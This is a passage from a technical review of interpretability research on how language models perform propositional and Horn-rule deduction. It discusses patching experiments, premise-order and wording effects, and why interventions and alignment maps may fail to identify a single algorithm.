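*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of logical expression. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must immediately answer "true" or "false" for C. Evaluating an expression like this is easier to plan than chaining Horn rules because the problem specifies what to compute. About half of the 20,000 problems have two steps, with an intermediate variable to work out first.

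The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They overwrote what each model computed at the facts, the expression or the query with an average vector, one layer at a time. Overwriting the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. This order held in all four models, for one-step and two-step deductions, and when the expression came before the facts.

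They then patched individual tokens and found that most of the effect came from the last tokens of segments: the truth value that ends a fact, the last token of the expression and the last token of the query. In late layers, the truth values still had some effect after most of the information had moved to other tokens, and this effect tended to be larger on harder problems (average correlation 0.45).

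These stages show when the model needs information from each part of the prompt, but they aren't enough to identify its algorithm, because many algorithms would read the facts early and produce the answer late. A more specific test for the two-step problems would be to change only the value of the intermediate variable and check whether the answer changes as the second step requires.

The roles of individual heads were clearest in Qwen3. In the 14B model, removing the 64 heads most involved in retrieving facts lowered the margin between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while removing 64 heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. In Llama, removing eight heads of any role had about the same effect as removing 64. Mistral also did much worse after heads with no assigned role were removed, so the results are weaker evidence of what individual heads do in these two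 models.

All of these analyses use only pairs of problems that the model answered correctly both before and after a change that reversed the answer, so the results can't explain the models' errors, as Chen, Yan and colleagues acknowledge. With the facts first, this filter kept about 75% of the pairs for Qwen3 but only 35–40% for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both problems in a pair right a quarter of the time, so some of the pairs kept for the weaker models may reflect lucky guesses rather than successful reasoning.

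Accuracy by type of expression shows how far these models are from following an exact procedure. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved every problem based on De Morgan's laws but only 54.1% of those based on "A and not A", which is false whatever A is. Running out of reasoning steps is unlikely to explain this gap on its own, because "A and not A" is the simpler expression.

### Heads that help write a proof

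*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) covers rules with two premises and proofs of several steps. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 wrote out traces in a fixed format. For the A-to-G problem, such a trace would list the known statements A and B, apply the first rule to them, add C, and write out the longer list before the next step. Each problem had 8 to 18 rules and facts, and the prompt included up to nine solved examples.

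The models predicted most of the text with high confidence, such as the punctuation and the conclusion of a rule already selected. Their confidence was lower for the three decisions that determine how the proof continues: which premise to start from, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply.

The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact, a rule or the search order in the examples, and patched attention heads to see which ones affected each decision. Heads that read the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the decisions. Choosing a rule depended on very few heads. In Llama, patching a single head could raise the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

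To test whether these heads matter for whole proofs, Nguyen and colleagues set their outputs to zero, which removed about 3% of all heads. The share of correct steps fell from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama to almost zero. Removing 3% of heads at random did much less harm. Without the same heads, Phi-4 also did no better than guessing on two existing deduction benchmarks. It scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three.

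These heads don't seem to be used only for deduction, though. Removing all of them also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, considerably more than removing random heads. The experiment also shows only that the heads are necessary, so much of the computation may happen elsewhere, for example in the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers didn't examine.

A match with an algorithm also means something different here, because the solved examples in the prompt demonstrate the algorithm. The examples used breadth-first search, which tries earlier statements before newly derived ones. When the researchers switched the examples to depth-first search, the correct next premise also changed, and they found attention heads that responded to this change. The models were following the prompt's procedure, with many mistakes, so the traces don't show which procedure they would use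 on their own.

### The order of the premises

An exact forward chainer gives the same answer regardless of the order in which the rules are listed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do too in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using problems adapted from SimpleLogic. Every query was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole written proof was valid. The table gives results in percent for problems with 12 rules in the proof and no irrelevant rules. "Forward" means the rules are listed in the order the proof uses them.

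| Model | Order of rules | Correct | Says "not provable" | Invents a rule | Invents a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | forward | 96.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | shuffled | 82.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | reversed | 84.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | forward | 88.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | shuffled | 65.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 21.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | reversed | 57.5 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 |

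These models are long out of date, but their errors are still informative. A forward chainer that stops too early would err only by answering "not provable", whereas most of the errors GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L made were invented facts. Chen, Chi and colleagues explain that the models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared in the text, and that a model might make up the missing premise when the next rule didn't apply yet.

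Zhang and colleagues' construction would show no order effect, because it has no causal mask. A constructed transformer with a causal mask could show an order effect if it had to answer in a single pass, but under Tian and colleagues' theory, the logical order is unfavourable for a three-layer network on four steps. The pretrained models did best with the logical order. They also wrote out their steps, which would have let an exact reasoner look up each rule when it needed it.

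Evidence on order effects from other tasks is mixed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from two premises, one of them a generalisation with exceptions. Putting the specific premise first helped some models and hurt others. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model can reason successfully on a task where order doesn't affect the answer, even though its internal representations depend on the order.

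The order of facts and expressions still affects Qwen3's accuracy when it has to answer immediately. In Chen, Yan and colleagues' experiment, putting the expressions before the facts lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 92.6% to 88.3% on one-step problems and from 82.7% to 61.7% on two-step ones. The causal mask may partly explain this, because it prevents the model from using later facts when it processes the expressions.

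*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) found much smaller effects of sentence order in newer GPT models. Its problems describe a line of people with sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the sentences were already in random order, so this compares one random order with another. It doesn't test whether the models would do better with the sentences in logical order, which had the largest effect in 2024.

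### The same problem in other words

A constructed reasoner should be even less sensitive to wording than to order. Zhang and colleagues' construction represents each statement by a random vector, so it can't favour a conclusion for sounding plausible. If a language model accepts "whales are mammals" more readily than "whales are fish" when equivalent rules support each statement, the model is using something besides the rules.

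Believable content can also make a benchmark misleading. Jiang and Zhai cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. Many of the answers may have been guessable from the content of the questions alone. A controlled test of believability would need logically identical problems with more and less plausible statements, which this comparison lacked.

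Jiang and Zhai's own experiment does keep the logic identical, but it varies the wording rather than how believable the statements are. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%, so the new words weren't harder for every model.

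Reversing every sentence, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 9 points and GPT-5's (with minimal reasoning) by about 11, beyond the effect of reshuffling. A constructed reasoner would give the same answers as long as its first layer translated both phrases into the same relation. The models' errors could likewise come from reading the sentences rather than from the deduction that follows. Jiang and Zhai point out that comparing answers alone can't distinguish between these two sources of error.

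### Longer chains, with and without written reasoning

Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. It answered without any reasoning text at the lowest level, but wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering at the other three. The original and reworded versions of each problem had the same answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 people | Reworded, 4–1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Reworded, 2,048 people |
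|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

Written reasoning removed nearly all errors on problems with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, a gap of 29 points remained between two versions of the same problems even at high effort, although the model hadn't run out of space for its reasoning. The presentation of the problems also changed at this size, so length may not be the only cause.

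The number of people doesn't measure proof depth, because each question is about the two ends of the line and can be answered from a single sentence about Amy. If she is at one end and in front of anybody, she must be at the front. A model could use this shortcut without following the chain, so the scores show how reliably GPT-5.4 handles long inputs and rewording, not how many rules it can chain. Horn problems with several premises, sorted by proof depth, would be a better test of chaining.

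None of these studies compares a language model's errors with those of a deduction algorithm problem by problem. The closest is *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses a theory of human reasoning to predict particular wrong answers. More capable models didn't get more answers right overall, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted fallacies. Reversing the order of the premises often prevented these fallacies, as it does in people. An exact deduction algorithm would not make these errors in either order.

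The same method could work for forward or backward chaining with a limit on the number of steps, but the problems would have to be hard enough for the model to make a useful number of errors. With high effort, GPT-5.4 made only about two errors on the 1,800 original problems with up to 1,024 people, too few to compare with any algorithm.

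## Why a good fit may not identify the algorithm

Even when a network makes many errors, its answers may fit several algorithms equally well. Suppose five procedures could explain them. The first is forward chaining that stops after two rounds, and the second is backward chaining that goes back at most two levels of rules. The third and fourth also chain forward and backward level by level, but instead of a depth limit they have a limit of three rules in total. The fifth is a shortcut that answers yes if the problem has at least four rules. In every problem below, A is the only fact and E is the query.

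| | Rules | Right answer | Forward, 2 rounds | Backward, 2 levels | Forward, 3 rules | Backward, 3 rules | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→B, B→E, F→G, G→H | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | A→B, F→E | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | A→B, B→E | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | A→B, B→C, C→E | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | A→B, A→H, A→J, B→E | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
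| 6 | A→B, B→E, F→E, G→E | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

On a test of problems like 1 and 2, all five procedures would score 100%. Such a test is plausible, because provable queries in SimpleLogic tend to come with more rules. Problem 3 exposes the counting shortcut, and problem 4 separates a limit on depth from a limit on the number of rules. In problem 5, forward chaining uses its three rules on B, H and J and never reaches E. In problem 6, backward chaining uses them on the three rules that conclude E, leaving none to prove B.

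The results in the table don't distinguish between the two depth-limited procedures, and testing more problems wouldn't help, because a shortest proof has the same depth measured from either end. A sharp drop in accuracy beyond some depth is therefore not evidence of which direction a network reasons in.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actual networks, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple chain without feedback. At the moment they respond, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so setting the input and reading the output cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit as well would distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

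### When the map does the deduction

To look inside a network, researchers have to decide which part of its activations represents each variable of the algorithm. A variable such as "D is proved" may be spread over many neurons, so they often re-express a layer's vector in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an *alignment map*. They then patch some of the new coordinates and convert the result back. They usually train the map so that these patches produce the predicted output.

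The map itself can compute part of the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits with four binary inputs. The first computes P (whether the first two inputs are equal) and Q (whether the last two are equal), then outputs whether P equals Q. The second also computes P, but it computes the final answer R directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. No component of the second circuit holds Q, but a map can define Q as "P equals R", because P equals R exactly when Q is true. Under that map, swaps in the second circuit have the same effects as in the first.

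Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable map always exists if it may be arbitrarily complex. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different vectors, so it loses no information about the input.
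- In every layer, each possible answer has some vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map as a kind of lookup table. Since a layer's vector still determines the whole input, the map can set its new coordinates to whatever the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, it can return a vector that leads to the algorithm's answer. An exact network for SimpleLogic with enough layers would therefore match forward chaining, backward chaining and rule composition. The fourth condition still rules out some matches, because a four-layer network has too few layers for six intermediate results that each depend on the one before.

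Sutter and colleagues found that even networks that couldn't do a task matched an algorithm for it. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded which of the two people was the giver. They tested four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two larger ones learned the task. With a flexible map, itself a neural network, all four matched the algorithm perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. The two smaller models also matched it after training, though less well. The problem therefore extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, because the theorem assumes a network that solves the task.

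One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while a flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task too. *Parasite Features* (2026) also finds that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. And if a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map can miss it, so a failed match isn't strong evidence against the algorithm.

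Held-out tests are a better safeguard if the new problems are different enough. The main test used new sentences, but they contained the same names as the sentences used to fit the map. When the researchers tested with different names, they found no working map for the random network. For the trained network, the flexible map still matched perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which computation a system implements is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. For deduction, this would mean fitting the map on some statements and rule graphs and testing it on others. But the experiment with new names used only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a wrong algorithm would have failed.

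### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible *circuit*, a part of the network that might produce the behaviour by itself. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly. On average, about 536 logic-gate interpretations were consistent with each circuit's activations.

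They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each one's variables. They found 159 mappings from variables to neurons, including some for each algorithm, in which every interchange intervention had the predicted effect, so these interventions couldn't distinguish between the two algorithms.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits increased from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, up to four gates.

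Some of these explanations describe the same algorithm. For example, if forward chaining fits equally well in two sets of neurons, both results support forward chaining. The task also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so it rules out few explanations. Deduction problems vary far more and should rule out more, though nobody has counted how many would remain.

Larger models also have alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some of them must add up to nearly the same final vector, and small differences between these vectors don't change the answer if it scores far enough above the alternatives. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that the circuit that researchers find can change substantially when they replace their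 examples with equivalent ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same kind of variation in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but it found that the different circuits were functionally interchangeable, so different circuits don't necessarily implement different algorithms.

Sometimes there are few alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high. He and colleagues searched all 144 attention heads in each of five small language models, using the same kind of name task as Sutter and colleagues. In each model, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer. This result makes it fairly certain where the information is, but it doesn't determine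 how the model computed it.

### What one attention pattern can hide

For some tasks, theorists can describe all the solutions of a certain kind, yet a trained network may look nothing like the construction they had in mind. One such task is predicting the next closing bracket in a string with several types of brackets, where "[", for example, must be closed by "]". An earlier construction solved this with a stack-like attention pattern, in which each position attends to the last unclosed bracket.

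Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether trained transformers do the same. They first considered two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if the two brackets of each matched pair cancel out:

$$u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

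where $u$ is what a bracket contributes to the information that attention gathers at the last position. If a pair left a remainder, one could insert that pair so many times that the remainder would drown out the bracket that is still open. Many attention patterns meet this condition. Even a network that attends equally to every earlier position can solve the task.

The researchers then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their attention patterns were typically not stack-like and varied with the random starting weights. On a measure of how much two patterns differ, 40 networks averaged 2.20 on one test string, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

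A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative about the algorithm. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some of a large random transformer's weights to zero can make it closely approximate either of two transformers that do different things, while keeping any one chosen matrix identical in both versions.

So a trained network may run an exact algorithm without showing the attention pattern of a particular construction. The balance condition is a better test, because every perfect solution in this class must meet it. Networks that came closer to meeting it also did better on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, and training them to meet it improved their accuracy on such strings. A comparable requirement for Horn rules would be that a rule with an unproved premise never affects the answer, wherever the network stores that rule.

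### Reading theory off trained networks

A network can fail at a task that its architecture can do. Trained BERT failed on SimpleLogic, though the same architecture succeeds with hand-set weights. Success can depend on details of training. Vompa and Tammet, whose networks did much better when they also learned to write out steps, report that training converged only if weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also applied to the weights in the rescaling steps. Without that setting, an eight-layer transformer might have seemed incapable of deduction. Chance can also matter. In one of five further training runs, Sutter and colleagues' largest model never learned the name task.

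An algorithm found in one trained network may also not appear in another. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks were trained to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All were 100% accurate, but ten networks needed two hidden units to carry this information, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In a language model, the number of heads needed for the name task went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The algorithm may have stayed the same despite these differences in where the information is. But in Ye and colleagues' experiments on graph connectivity, the choice of training graphs determined whether a network learned an exact method or learned to guess. The number of layers can also change the method. To follow three rules, Tian and colleagues' three-layer network had to join rules in parallel, whereas a four-layer network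 could take one step per layer.

Theorists also make assumptions that trained networks don't meet. One is *hard attention*, in which a head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. Ordinary attention spreads some weight over the others, and the amount depends on how many there are. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, suppose one rule has proved D and $m$ other rules with the same conclusion haven't. The head's weight on the right rule is then

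$$\frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\beta/4}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharp the attention is. With $\beta = 20$ and 29 other rules, the weight is 0.84, just enough for the construction, which needs 0.8. With 119 others it falls to 0.55, and the network no longer treats D as proved. The theorem avoids this by choosing a large enough $\beta$. Training on small problems need not make attention that sharp, which may also be why Pan and colleagues' networks failed on larger formulas.

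Assuming exact arithmetic causes a similar gap. Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, but their proof assumes weights and activations have unlimited precision. With real numbers, one coordinate could store a whole problem in its decimal places. Computers round these numbers, so some matches that exist in theory may be impossible in practice. We can therefore learn little about trained networks from a construction that depends on such precision.

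Extra information in the input makes a match easier to get. The role labels in Vompa and Tammet's input, for example, replace much of the parsing that Zhang and colleagues' construction does in its first layer. A match under these conditions supports a claim about deduction, but not about deduction from ordinary sentences, where a model can also fail by misreading the text. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests how large the effect can be. When they supplied the first layer, which is half of the solution, instead of training it, the average difference between the networks' attention patterns dropped from about 2.2 to 0.24.

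### A test with the rivals named in advance

A more convincing test would begin by listing rival procedures, each with its limits and default answer, and recording what each one predicts for every problem and intervention. He and colleagues worked in this order with seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before intervening, they registered claims about circuits and the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, and for 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. These claims were about which components carry an answer, so the method remains unproven for whole algorithms.

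Next, the researchers would choose problems on which the rivals disagree. The same paper proves a lower bound on the average number of trials needed to establish a claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

Here $D^*$ is the average information that each trial provides against the closest alternative. Suppose a noisy forward chainer answers yes to 10% of problems like number 5 in the table, and a noisy backward chainer to 90%. If these are the only two candidates, each such problem provides $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$ units of information. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 1.7 problems. If only one problem in a hundred is of this kind and the candidates agree on the rest, the bound rises to 170. If they agree on every problem, $D^*$ is zero and no number of problems can distinguish them.

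A rival algorithm's limits, such as the number of rounds, should be chosen using a separate set of problems so that they can't be adjusted to fit the test. Error agreement, measured with $\kappa$ at a fixed proof depth, would then show which rival fails on the same problems as the network. Computing $\kappa$ between networks trained from different starting weights would also help. If these networks agree with each other much more than with any rival, they share a method that isn't among the rivals.

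Interventions are still necessary, because answers alone can't separate depth-limited forward and backward chaining. Take a problem with the fact A, the rules A→B, B→E and F→G, and the query E. After one step, forward chaining has recorded that B is proved, backward chaining has recorded that B is what it needs to prove, and rule composition has recorded the new rule A→E. Suppose we replace this record with the one from a slightly different problem and leave the network time for only one more step. The three algorithms then predict different answers:

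| Source of the replacement | Forward chaining | Backward chaining | Rule composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem without the fact A | no | yes | yes |
| Same problem with F→E instead of B→E | yes | no | no |
| Same problem with the query G | yes | no | yes |

Each algorithm predicts at least one changed answer, which matters because a swap in the wrong place might change nothing. The researchers would choose the location and the alignment map on one set of problems, then keep both fixed while they test new statements, larger rule graphs and problems from another generator. They should also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network, and try to fit an algorithm they know to be wrong. If either passes on the held-out problems, the map itself is probably doing the deduction.
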